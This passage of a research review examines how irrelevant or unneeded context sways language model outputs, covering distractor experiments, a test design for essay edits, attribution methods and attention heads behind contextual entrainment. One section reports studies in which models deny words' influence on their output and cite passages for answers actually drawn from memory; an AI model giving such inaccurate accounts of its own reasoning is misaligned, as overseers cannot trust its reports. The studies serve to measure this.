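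The formula describes attention, and accuracy need not follow it. From 10% to 100% hard, the answer's share of attention in the example falls by a factor of eight, a larger proportional drop than the first. Accuracy levels off only if losing more attention does little further harm once the model has lost most of its attention on the answer. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, found a different pattern in Qwen2.5-1.5B: errors stayed rare until the share fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. A threshold like this would also produce an early collapse, but the first distractor or two might not noticeably reduce accuracy.

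### Competition or length?

Adding search results to a prompt makes it longer and also adds passages that compete with the one containing the answer, so either change could cause a fall in accuracy. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, kept the number and length of passages fixed. Each context held 20 excerpts of 50 words each, and one excerpt contained the answer. In the hard version, the other 19 were the top results of a keyword search. In the control, the researchers kept four of these and replaced the other 15 with real passages that the search had ranked far lower.

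They tested two small open models and counted exact answers as well as outputs that included the answer anywhere.

| Model | Exact, answer excerpt only | Exact, hard version | Exact, control | Gain in exact answers | Gain in answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 52.5% | 24.5% | 30.5% | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.5% | 22.0% | 26.5% | 4.5 | 9.0 |

All the gains, given in percentage points, are statistically distinguishable from zero except the 4.5 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose 95% confidence interval runs from −0.5 to 9.5. A third measure, which gives partial credit for overlapping words on a scale from 0 to 1, improved by 0.057 for Phi-2 and 0.068 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Since the two versions were almost the same length, competition must have caused at least part of the damage.

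The control recovered only about a fifth of the exact answers that Phi-2 had lost, and less for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The remaining loss cannot all be attributed to length, because four of the 19 hard distractors stayed in the context. With the scores from the 100-document example, replacing the other 15 would restore only about a third of the lost attention, even if length did no harm. The experiment therefore shows that competition matters, but it does not measure how much of the loss competition causes. The result also depends on the excerpts, since the gain in exact answers for Qwen2.5-1.5B vanished with 80-word excerpts.

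Gao and colleagues compared removing hard distractors step by step with removing random passages. Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both tests until the context had shrunk from 131,000 tokens to 47,000. Removing hard distractors was clearly better only when almost none of them remained. They conclude that filtering helps mainly by shortening the context.

But random passages also compete for attention. In the table above, Qwen2.5-7B scored 23.5 points lower with random passages than with the same amount of repeated filler, so removing random passages does more than shorten the text. In a further test, Gao and colleagues shortened the context while keeping the proportion of hard distractors constant, which cut the number of hard distractors to about a fifth. Some of the gain they attribute to the shorter context could come from having fewer passages competing for attention.

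Liu's results are stronger evidence for competition. Each context contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to recall the code. Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time with up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, but only 11% to 21% of the time when statements of the same form replaced the filler. Most of the loss came from statements that gave the river a different code. Five small models remained 97% to 100% accurate in contexts of up to 2,048 tokens when the added statements were only about other things.

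The large loss reflects less badly on the model than it seems to, because even a perfect reader could only guess when two statements give different codes for the river and nothing marks either as correct. Such a statement contradicts another part of the context, so it is hardly an irrelevant document. The small loss from statements that looked like the evidence but didn't give a different code is more useful here.

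### Does this carry over to editing?

In question answering, a distractor does harm when the model uses it instead of the right source. When the task is to correct a student's essay, the instruction already identifies the right text. The model can still fail by adding a sentence from the notes, even if it copies every sentence of the essay faithfully. Its attention to the essay could stay high throughout, so the attention share that Gao and colleagues calculate might not reveal the problem.

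Amiraz and colleagues suggest that their score could work for any task in which a model must tell relevant from distracting material, but they leave other tasks to future work. Grammar correction has no natural equivalent of "NO-RESPONSE", since the model can correct the essay whether or not the notes contain anything useful. One could ask the model whether the edit needs the notes, but it might answer no and still add the point about insurance to the essay.

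The importance of material that looks usable, like the neighbour's 10 months in the soap problem, probably does carry over. If so, debate notes full of ready-made objections should change a grammar edit more than an encyclopaedia article about how self-driving cars steer would, even though both are related to the topic.

The steep rise in harm from the first few distractors is less likely to carry over from questions with one right answer to essays. Once one distractor has made an answer wrong, the others can do little more harm. But an essay can take on an objection, then a proposed solution, then a new condition on its main claim, so ten suggestions could do far more damage than one, even if the model's attention followed the same curve.

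Some edits resemble questions with competing answers. In DELEGATE-52, for example, a model could find other names for the ledger's expense categories in the unneeded chart of accounts.

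## How can a test show that the extra document caused the change?

To show that an extra document changed a model's output, an experimenter has to repeat the task without the document, and then with other documents in its place. Removing the document shows whether it had an effect, and replacing it shows whether that effect came from its content or just from the additional text. The experimenter has to run each version several times because a model's output can vary even when the input is the same.

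Abdulhai and colleagues took the first step by comparing grammar edits made with and without an expert's feedback, but their figure labels the two conditions inconsistently. According to the panel titles, the larger shifts came from the edits with feedback, and the threefold increase depends on that reading. According to the caption, they came from the edits without feedback. If the caption is right, feedback cut the shift by about two-thirds, which would fit its effect on general revisions. A fuller experiment could settle which reading is correct and identify what in the attachment matters.

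### Four attachments and two instructions

Suppose the text is the student's essay on self-driving cars. The experimenter gives a model the essay in four versions of the context:

- with no attachment
- with an unrelated document, such as a guide to pruning fruit trees, that has as many tokens as the debate notes
- with the debate notes, which are related but unneeded
- with a newspaper's style sheet of the same length, which the task needs

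The test pairs each version with each of two instructions. The grammar-only instruction is to correct the language, follow the house style if one is attached, and leave every claim and the argument unchanged. The free-revision instruction is to improve the essay in any way, following any house style and using attached material where it helps. Both refer to a house style even when there is none, because the wording of each instruction has to stay the same for all four versions.

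| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Edit with no attachment against the original essay | Corrections and over-editing |
| Pruning guide against no attachment | The effect of having any extra text |
| Debate notes against pruning guide | The effect of the notes' content |
| Style sheet against pruning guide | Whether the model uses an attachment it needs |
| Effect of the notes under each instruction | Whether the instruction limits their use |

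The third comparison, under the grammar-only instruction, is the main test for over-reliance. Let $\bar y(x, d)$ be the average number of points from the debate notes that appear in the edited essay, given instruction $x$ and attachment $d$. The effect of the notes' content is

$$E_x = \bar y(x, d_{\text{notes}}) - \bar y(x, d_{\text{unrelated}}).$$

The subtraction is necessary because a model might mention insurance in an essay about self-driving cars even without the notes. Suppose grammar edits contain an average of 0.02 points that appear in the notes when nothing is attached, 0.03 when the pruning guide is attached, and 0.15 when the notes are attached. The content of the notes then accounts for 0.12 (0.15 − 0.03), and the presence of extra text accounts for 0.01 (0.03 − 0.02).

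The free-revision runs help to interpret an $E_{\text{grammar}}$ near zero. If $E_{\text{free}}$ is large, the model can use the notes but leaves them out when told to. If $E_{\text{free}}$ is also near zero, the notes may contain nothing useful to the model, and the test gives little evidence of whether it would leave out useful notes when told to. The style sheet helps to detect a model that ignores every attachment, because such a model would score perfectly on over-reliance but fail to follow the house style.

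The attachments being compared should have the same length and layout. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave each factual question seven one-sentence documents, which supported the right answer, contradicted it or were unrelated to it. For any one question, all seven had the same number of tokens for each model, so the question always began at the same position. An experimenter could trim longer attachments to match. If the notes are a bulleted list and the pruning guide is continuous prose, a difference between the edits might come from the format.

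The design still doesn't show which feature of the notes causes the change. Using several documents of each kind would help narrow this down and would keep the result from depending on one unusual pruning guide.

### Measuring random variation

The full design takes 13,760 edits if it uses 86 essays, as in the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, and runs each combination of essay, attachment and instruction 20 times. Twenty runs can still miss a rare change to a single essay. If material from the notes appears in 5% of an essay's edits, there is a 36% chance that it appears in none of the 20. Pooling the essays gives a more accurate estimate of the average effect, but learning whether a particular essay is unusually vulnerable takes many runs of that essay.

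If the score is a distance between texts, it is better to compare the edits with each other than with the original. Let $a$ and $a'$ be two separate edits made with the pruning guide, and $b$ and $b'$ two made with the notes. With bars for averages over many pairs,

$$D = \overline{\operatorname{dist}}(a, b) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,\overline{\operatorname{dist}}(a, a') + \overline{\operatorname{dist}}(b, b')\,\right].$$

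The bracket contains the distances that arise from randomness when the input stays the same. If the notes have no effect, $D$ is about zero. If the notes move the edits consistently, $D$ should be positive, even when the average distance from the original doesn't change.

Having the model always pick the most probable token would remove most of the randomness, but it would also hide some effects. If the notes raised the probability of a sentence about insurance from 1% to 40%, the most probable edit might still not contain it.

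### Ways to score a change

| Method | What it compares | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | Characters inserted, deleted or replaced | Penalises harmless rewording |
| Embedding shift | Numerical representations of meaning | Can miss a reversed claim |
| Parsed content | Facts or claims extracted from each version | Misses anything the parser leaves out |
| Model judge | Whatever the judge is asked about | Often accepts plausible text with serious errors |
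| Tracing new claims | Added claims and the attached document | Misses deletions and changes of emphasis |

Edit distance doesn't measure how much a sentence's meaning changes. Deleting "not" and a space from the student's opening sentence, "Self-driving cars should not be on public roads yet", changes four characters and reverses the claim. Rewording the whole sentence politely would change many more characters and might leave the claim intact.

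Laban and colleagues scored 9,851 documents that models had tried to restore to their original form. They compared the scores from the parsing programs they wrote for DELEGATE-52 with those from edit distance, word overlap, several embedding models and two model judges. The closest match came from GPT 5.4, which was asked to rate how similar two versions were in meaning. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.634 with the programs' scores, where 1 would mean the same ordering.

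The correlation fell to 0.474 for documents within 20% of the original's length. Squaring this gives about 0.22, which is the basis for the finding that generic similarity measures and a model judge capture at most 25% of the variance in the parsed score. This limit applies only to documents of similar length, since the same calculation for the full sample gives 40%. But grammar edits usually keep a text's length, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to them. The limit also describes variance in the documents' ranks rather than their scores.

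Edit distance and word overlap penalized harmless surface changes too heavily, while embeddings and judges penalized serious errors too lightly in documents that looked right. If a grammar edit added one well-written sentence from the notes, embeddings and judges would probably miss the addition.

These results use the parsed score as the ground truth, so some of the disagreement could come from flaws in the parsers. Laban and colleagues tested the parsers extensively but expect small biases to remain. The results also concern overall similarity, which is harder to judge than a specific question such as whether an edit mentions insurance.

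No ready-made parser can extract an essay's claims, but the experimenter can list them before running any edits. The claims in the student's paragraph are that self-driving cars should stay off public roads for now, that their software can't read a pedestrian's face, and that nobody knows who should pay after a crash. A judge then marks each claim as kept, weakened, reversed or missing, and lists any new claims. People should check a sample of these judgments without knowing which attachment each edit had.

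Abdulhai and colleagues used a simple version of this in their separate study of people writing with a chatbot. They had GPT-4o label essays on whether money leads to happiness as for, against or neutral. Labeling the grammar edits and their originals the same way would provide the missing count of changed conclusions.

### Tracing a claim to the document

A sentence about insurance in the edited essay resembles the notes, but it may not have come from them. The experimenter can test this by changing the notes to propose a national compensation fund instead of no-fault insurance, then running the edit again. If the new essay proposes a compensation fund, the idea almost certainly came from the notes. If it still proposes no-fault insurance, the model probably supplied that idea itself.

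Abbas, Zia and Windridge used this method in *Cited but Unused* (2026) to trace answers in retrieval-augmented generation. They replaced a value, usually a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. An answer with the false value came from the passages, and one with the original value came from the model's memory. Across six open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers they could classify came from memory.

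The experimenters at first changed the text of the passages but not the titles, so a model could still read the true date in a heading. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates. The rate also depended on the size of the change. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when a date was moved by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when it was moved by 120 to 200 years. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model often detected the false values, and in about a quarter of all cases it gave both dates and disputed the source. When a set of notes is altered for a test, a replacement therefore has to be plausible and appear everywhere the original did, including in filenames.

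### Steady averages and prediction flips

An average score can hide changes in individual outputs, even when each output is scored well. In a hypothetical test, a model answers 1,000 questions with and without an extra document. With the document, 40 correct answers become wrong and 38 wrong answers become correct. Accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points, although 78 answers (7.8%) changed between right and wrong.

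The test also needs repeated runs without the document, to measure how many answers change by chance. If rerunning the same 1,000 questions flips about 70 answers, randomness could explain nearly all of the 78 flips seen with the document. If it flips only five, the document has clearly changed many answers. Comparing average accuracy cannot distinguish these two cases.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found this pattern in recent models. They placed about 10,000 tokens of unrelated pseudo-words, which are random strings of three to eight letters, before questions from four benchmarks. Eight models each answered every question 20 times without the pseudo-words and 20 times with them, twice with each of ten different sets.

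Let $s_{i0}$ be the probability that a model answers question $i$ correctly without the strings, and $s_{ij}$ the probability with set $j$ of the $M$ sets. The change for one question, and the instability across $N$ questions, are

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s_{ij} - s_{i0}, \qquad \mathrm{INS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|.$$

Gains and losses cancel in the average of $\Delta_i$ but not in the instability score, which uses only their size. If every answer were certain to be right or wrong, the score would equal the share of flipped answers, 7.8% in the invented case. Zhang and colleagues also report the average loss among the tenth of questions whose accuracy fell most. The table gives their results for five models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Accuracy is in per cent and the other columns are in percentage points.

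| Model | Accuracy without strings | Change in accuracy | Instability | Loss in worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

GPT-4.1's average accuracy did not change, but accuracy on its worst tenth of questions fell by almost 20 points. GPT-5.5 was the steadiest, with average accuracy changing by at most 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks. But the strings raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average accuracy by 8.5 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 5.9 points on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

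The instability and worst-tenth figures are corrected for chance. If a model gets a question right half the time, with or without the strings, its scores in two sets of 20 trials will still differ by about 13 points on average, and these differences don't cancel out when their absolute values are used. Zhang and colleagues estimated the effect of chance by drawing both the "with" and "without" groups from runs without strings. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, chance accounted for 2.2 of the 4.6 points of instability they first measured.

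The remaining changes are too consistent to be noise. When the researchers split each model's trials in half, the changes on individual MMLU-Pro questions had an average correlation of 0.73 between the two halves. Between different models, the average correlation was 0.00, so a developer can't find the vulnerable questions by testing someone else's model. Answers changed somewhat more on questions where a model was already unsure, but its uncertainty did not predict whether they would get better or worse.

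Letting GPT-5.4 reason a little before answering sharply reduced the instability, though its answers to some questions still got much worse. The main results are for models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so they probably overstate the problem for models that reason at length.

Even ten tokens of pseudo-words produced some instability, so no attachment is neutral, including the unrelated document in the editing test. For GPT-5.4, the questions affected by 10 tokens were largely different from those affected by 10,000, which is a good reason to match the lengths of the related and unrelated documents closely. The essay results should also include the worst tenth and the share with a changed claim, because the average shift could stay the same while three of the 86 essays acquired a new conclusion.

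A count of flips can miss changes as well. Liu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models*, point out that context can lower the probability of an answer from 95% to 51% without changing which answer is most likely. They use a measure called susceptibility, which compares whole distributions over possible answers $A$ to a question $q$ as the context $C$ varies:

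$$\chi(q) = I(C; A \mid q) = \mathbb{E}_c\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A \mid c, q) \,\|\, p(A \mid q)\big)\big]$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. In this formula, $p(A \mid q)$ is the average over the sampled contexts, so if every context changed the answer in the same way, the score would be zero. Detecting such a shared effect requires runs with no document.

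### Leave-one-out attribution

When a context contains many parts, an experimenter may want to know which of them influenced an output that already exists. Leave-one-out attribution removes one part at a time and measures how much less probable the output becomes. In the version described by Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, the score of part $s_i$ for a response $R$, with query $Q$ and context $C$, is

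$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\}).$$

If the sentence about insurance is 100 times as probable with the debate notes as without them, the notes score $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. A score near zero would mean that removing the notes made little difference, and a negative score would mean that the sentence became more probable without them.

In this calculation, the model only computes the probability of the existing essay, so the result shows how strongly the notes supported those words but not what the model would have written without the notes. Most of a grammar edit is copied from the original and would be probable either way, so scoring the new sentence separately should give a clearer result than scoring the whole essay.

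A context with $n$ parts requires $n + 1$ calculations, one with the full context and one for each part removed. Liu and colleagues speed this up by reusing stored results for the text before the removed part, testing paragraphs before sentences, and using a small model in place of a large one. Together these can make the calculation more than 300 times faster. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that estimates the scores for every token in a prompt. If the effects of removing tokens satisfy a stability condition, the number of calculations depends on the accuracy required and not on the length of the prompt. They tested the method on a small retrieval task.

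Even when they are computed quickly, leave-one-out scores can be near zero for two parts that supply the same idea, as can the measure proposed by Sengupta and colleagues. Abbas and colleagues found that leave-one-out scores poorly distinguished answers based on the passages from answers based on memory. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the results ranged from 0.541 to 0.667 across the six models. They say this is because the model can often produce the same value from the remaining passages or from memory.

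Turning the scores into labels can also mark part of the context as a source of the answer when the whole context barely mattered. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) discards negative scores, converts the rest into shares of their total, and treats a part as a source if its share is at least $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of parts. The largest share is always at least $1/k$, so at least one part will count as a source whenever any score is even slightly positive.

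### Can models report what influenced them?

Asking the model whether it used the notes would take much less work than running any of these tests. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could recognise the influence of single words. They removed one word at a time from a model's written reasoning and checked whether its most probable next word changed. In one case, removing "and" lowered the probability of "complete" from 14.4% to 8.5%, so that "significant", at 12.1%, became the most probable next word. When the researchers showed the same model its reasoning with "and" marked and asked whether deleting it would change the next word, the model answered no.

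"Phantom context influence" occurs when a word in the context affects a model's output but the model denies it. Across four open models and three benchmarks, the models denied the influence of 10.7% to 79.7% of the words whose removal had changed the next word. Larger models from the same family did not do consistently better.

These rates are good evidence that the models' answers to such questions are unreliable, but the task is also very hard. When two candidate words are almost equally probable, nearly any change can switch which one is more probable, and a person reading the text could not predict the switch either. Human annotators and two outside models (GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1) largely agreed with the tested models' answers, which suggests that the tested models judge the marked word much as any reader would, without special access to what influenced them.

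In a second test, Jiang and colleagues removed words from the prompt and measured the effect on the probability of the whole response. They also asked the models whether removing a word would change the response's claims or numbers. Models denied the influence of 9.1% to 68.0% of the words that had a substantial effect. Some of these denials may have been correct, because removing a word can make a particular wording much less probable without altering any claim. The prompt for this question also told the models that common function words are almost always filler, which encouraged them to answer no.

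Afendulev and colleagues asked more broadly whether an answer came from the document or from the model's own knowledge. When asked for the capital of France, a model answers "Paris" whether the document states this or describes melting snow, but it reports the document as its source in the first case and its own knowledge in the second.

To find out what such reports depend on, the researchers changed the intermediate results that a model stores for each token and uses to process later tokens. After the model answered, they deleted or replaced the stored results for the document, then asked about the source of the answer. In the main experiment, none of the four models changed its report, even though the models could quote the replacement document. Next, the researchers kept the document's stored results and replaced those for the question and answer with results from a run with a different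 document. The report then matched the other run every time.

The models' reports therefore depended on a trace left from producing the answer, not only on rereading the document to see whether it matched the answer. This makes it at least possible for a report to contain real information about how the model produced the answer.

This doesn't show how accurate the reports are in general, as Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge, because they included only runs in which the original answer and report were the expected ones. The trace may also record that a supporting document was available, whether or not the model needed it. A model that knows the capital of France would answer "Paris" without the document, so its report that the answer came from the document would be misleading about the cause.

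Citations are another kind of report, and they have the same weakness. In the experiment by Abbas and colleagues, the four largest models cited a passage for 89% to 100% of the answers they had given from memory, about as often as for answers taken from the passages. The usual check, in which a second model judges whether the passages support the claim, separated the two groups no better than chance. In ordinary use, a model that answers from memory can often find a passage that agrees with it, and then it cites a passage that supports the claim but isn't where the claim came from.

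None of the three studies asked a model to explain an edit. The test with four attachments could include this with little extra work, by asking after each grammar edit whether the notes had influenced it. The experimenter could then check whether models report using the notes more often when an edit contains an altered detail planted in the notes, such as the compensation fund.

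## What happens inside the model when unneeded context enters the output?

Once a word has appeared in a language model's context, the model becomes more likely to write it, even if the word is irrelevant to the task. This effect is called contextual entrainment. It depends partly on a small share of the model's attention heads, and switching those heads off weakens it. Most of the evidence comes from small models that complete a sentence with a single word. The effect may explain how a point from the debate notes could get into a corrected essay, but none of the experiments involved essays.

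### Logits, attention heads and the residual stream

A model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function, which also sets the shares of attention, turns these logits into probabilities. A token can therefore become less probable because its own logit falls or because other tokens' logits rise.

For each position in the text, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which it updates layer by layer. Attention heads add information from earlier positions. A small network called an MLP then processes each position separately and adds, for example, facts associated with the word there. If $r$ is the list before a layer and $o_1, \dots, o_n$ are the outputs of that layer's heads, the heads change the list to $r'$ and the MLP then changes it to $r''$:

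$$r' = r + o_1 + \dots + o_n, \qquad r'' = r' + \text{MLP}(r')$$

The model computes the next token's logits from the final list of numbers at the last position. Each attention head's output is added to the list at each position, so an experimenter can set one head's output to zero and see how the logits change. This gives better evidence of cause than measuring how much the model attends to something, such as a user's stored memories.

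### How a word gains probability by being present

Niu and colleagues gave five models short factual questions, with and without a piece of text in front. The questions came from LRE, a public collection of facts sorted by relation, such as countries and their capitals. When the question was what colour mangoes are on the inside, the text could be one of four kinds:

- related: "On the inside, bananas are white."
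- irrelevant: "The capital of Canada is Ottawa."
- random: the single word "Promotion"
- counterfactual: "On the inside, bananas are green."

For a token $w$ that appears in the context $c$, the effect on the answer to a question $q$ is the change in log-probability:

$$\Delta \log P(w) = \log P(w \mid c, q) - \log P(w \mid q)$$

Contextual entrainment is a positive average change for tokens that appear in the context. A change of 2.3 corresponds to a tenfold rise in probability, and a change of 4.6 to a hundredfold rise.

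All five models showed the effect with every kind of context. Niu and colleagues report that the probability of a token from the context can rise by a factor of 10 to 100. The table gives the average probabilities for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Context | Distracting token, before | Distracting token, after | Right answer, before | Right answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | 0.48% | 3% | 39% | 47% |
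| Irrelevant | 0.008% | 0.25% | 38% | 35% |
| Random | 0.034% | 0.35% | 38% | 34% |

The distracting token became about 30 times as probable with irrelevant context and 10 times as probable with a random word. With related context, its probability rose about sixfold but started much higher, since "white" is a plausible colour for a fruit. Counterfactual statements had a stronger effect than true ones.

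The result for random words is the most surprising, because no fact or rule of grammar makes "Promotion" a better answer to a question about mangoes. It also distinguishes entrainment, which doesn't need a repeated cue, from induction, a known form of copying in which a model that has seen A followed by B writes B when A appears again.

Even after a thirtyfold rise, however, the irrelevant token has only a 1 in 400 chance of being the next word. Related context also made the right answer more likely on average, probably because a parallel fact shows what kind of answer fits, as in the earlier example about the language of Argentina. The probability of the right answer rose from 23% to 56% for questions about a country's language, but fell from 36% to 28% for questions about a landmark's continent.

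### Switching off 36 attention heads

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, far too many to test every combination. Niu and colleagues instead attached an adjustable switch to each head and trained the switches while leaving the model itself unchanged. In effect, the training maximised

$$\ell(\text{right}) - \ell(\text{distracting}) - \frac{\lambda}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H} p_h,$$

where $\ell$ is a token's logit, $p_h$ is the probability that head $h$ is off, $|H|$ is the number of heads, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for switching heads off. The first part rewards a wide gap between the right answer and the distracting token, and the second keeps the number of disabled heads small.

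For country capitals, the search selected 36 heads. The table shows the effect of switching them off, measured on prompts that the search had not used.

| Measure | Heads | No context | With context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank of the distracting token | On | 1,756.7 | 37.5 |
| Average rank of the distracting token | Off | 1,707.3 | 1,289.6 |
| Logit gap between right and distracting tokens | On | 10.76 | 7.69 |
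| Logit gap between right and distracting tokens | Off | 11.62 | 13.20 |

Turning off the heads moved the distracting token most of the way back to the rank it had without context. The logit gap became wider than it had been without context, so the intervention did more than cancel the distraction.

In one example, the context said that the capital of Germany is Moscow, and the question asked for the capital of Nigeria. The right answer, Abuja, still ranked first, but Berlin ranked second and Moscow fourth. With the 36 heads turned off, Berlin dropped to 53rd and Moscow to 68th. Berlin did not appear in the context, so the statement had also promoted an associated word.

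Across the whole test set, the right answer had an average rank of 1.00 in all four conditions, so the context made wrong answers more probable but never the most probable. The results are strong evidence that the heads affect the probabilities, but the capital-city test contained no errors for the intervention to correct.

Niu and colleagues describe the side effects of turning the heads off as small to negligible. With two examples in the prompt, the model ranked the correct spelling of a scrambled word among its top three choices 91.6% of the time, down from 94.6%. Simple addition was unaffected. The results for recalling other facts are harder to use because the altered model's published top-three and top-ten scores are identical in all 15 relations, which suggests a mistake in the table. Top-one scores fell from 72.0% to 54.5% for the country of a landmark and rose from 37.0% to 60.3%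 for a country's language. Niu and colleagues consider top-one scores too unstable to use, since some questions have several acceptable answers.

The selection of heads is also unstable. Five further searches on country capitals found between 60 and 96 heads each. For any two of these searches, the heads found by both made up 32% to 55% of the heads found by either. Random selection would give 3% to 5%, so chance alone doesn't explain the overlap, but other heads may be able to serve the same function.

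### Whole sentences

A copied point usually takes more than one word. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, therefore measured how much more likely a model becomes to repeat an entire sentence $c$ from its context. They averaged the change in log-probability over the sentence's tokens:

$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{i=1}^{|c|}\big[\log P(c_i \mid c, q, c_{<i}) - \log P(c_i \mid q, c_{<i})\big]$$

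Across 16 relations, the average for Llama-3.1-8B was 2.11, which makes each token about eight times as probable. A six-token sentence therefore becomes about 300,000 times as probable, although an out-of-place sentence starts from a very low probability. Some of the increase must come from induction. When the model reaches "France" in "Paris is part of France", the calculation has already given it the first four words, which are a strong cue for the fifth.

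Liu and Chu also let the models answer freely and counted correct answers. For the question of which country Tokyo is in, the context was either a true statement about another city, such as "Paris is part of France", or a false one about Tokyo, such as "Tokyo is part of France".

| Model | No context | True statement about something else | False statement about the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 79.4% | 44.7% | 22.4% |
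| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 79.2% | 73.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 57.0% | 7.6% | 29.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 80.8% | 74.3% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 67.4% | 54.4% | 38.1% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 80.8% | 81.4% | 64.6% |

The base version of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.4% to 22.4% when the context included a false statement. But this is a knowledge conflict, because the context contains a competing answer that a model could reasonably be expected to follow. The true statements are a better test of over-reliance, because a model doesn't need a fact about Paris to say where Tokyo is.

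Liu and Chu's base models still lost a lot of accuracy when given true statements, whereas Niu and colleagues found that related facts made the right answer more probable. The prompt format may explain the difference. Niu and colleagues' prompts stopped where the answer belonged, but Liu and Chu's base models had to recognise that a question called for an answer. Gemma's base version did much worse with a true statement than with a false one, which suggests that it often stopped answering the question properly. The instruction-tuned versions, which are closer to a chatbot, lost only about 4 points on average with a true statement.

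Context also affected the opinions models gave. Liu and Chu put a statement about one survey question before a different question. For example, a statement expressing a wish for neighbours with the same customs came before "How important is family in your life?" When a model's original answer was supportive, it stayed supportive 82% of the time after a supportive statement and 73% of the time after an opposing one. The difference is more informative than either rate, because some answers would probably change sides by chance. Liu and Chu used embeddings to decide which side an answer was on, and embeddings can confuse opposing claims about the same subject.

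### Larger models copy differently

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured the same kind of logit change in seven Cerebras-GPT models, an older open family with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. From the smallest model to the largest, the boost that a false statement gave to its wrong answer fell from 9.69 to 2.30, and the boost that a related true statement gave to a token fell from 7.06 to 3.90. But the boost for a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. The Pythia family showed the same pattern.

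They interpret this as the result of two abilities that improve with model size: copying from the context and rejecting claims that don't fit what the model knows. A random word makes no claim, so the model has nothing to reject.

The debate notes are meaningful and related to the essay, so these results suggest that a larger model would copy less from them. Liu and Chu's results for models of up to 72 billion parameters only partly support this. In the opinion task, the boost to an exact sentence from the context fell from 3.91 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 3.35 in the largest. But the boost to sentences on a similar topic that had not appeared in the prompt was larger in bigger models, at about 0.4–0.6 in the smallest models of each family and about 0.8–1.0 in the largest. A larger model might therefore be less likely to copy a line from the notes and more likely to write a new sentence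 on a similar topic, which the student would find harder to notice.

### Does each relation have its own heads?

Niu and colleagues repeated their search with 14 other relations and found different sets of heads, ranging from 30 heads for a country's language to 110 for the company behind a product. They concluded that entrainment heads are specific to a relation or task. If so, a general remedy would be difficult, because a page of notes can contain many kinds of relation.

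The results already showed some carry-over between relations. Switching off the heads for country capitals widened the logit gap for a country's largest city 98% as much as switching off the largest-city heads did. For company headquarters, the figure was only 27%.

In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) tested this carry-over in Llama-3.1-8B using 19 relations from four families, such as part and whole (a wheel and a car) or kinds of thing (a sparrow and a bird). Each distractor was a true fact of the same form as the question. For example, "The capital of Japan is Tokyo" came before a question about the capital of China.

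Let $M$ be the logit of the right answer minus that of the distracting one. For a set of heads $S$, the recovery is

$$R_S = \frac{M_S(\text{distracted}) - M(\text{distracted})}{M(\text{clean}) - M(\text{distracted})},$$

where $M_S$ is the value with the heads in $S$ off. A recovery of 0 means that switching them off did nothing, and 1 means that it exactly cancelled the distraction. Zheng and Shi included only cases where the distractor had reduced $M$ by at least 0.5, about three quarters of the total.

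| Source of the 80 heads | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Search on the same relation | 1.40 |
| Search on another relation in the same family | 0.96 |
| Search on a relation in a different family | 0.84 |
| One search on all relations together | 1.46 |
| Random heads | −0.09 |

Zheng and Shi conclude that relations share a core set of heads, with smaller additions for each family and relation. If every relation had separate heads, heads from a different family should recover about as much as random heads, and if all relations used identical heads, the family should make no difference.

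Of the 80 heads found by the combined search, 75 also appeared in at least one of the 19 single-relation searches. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each of those searches selected 80 heads, so about 63 of any 80 heads would appear at least once by chance. The average overlap with a single search is more convincing, at 33 heads compared with about 6 expected by chance. Results for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B were similar.

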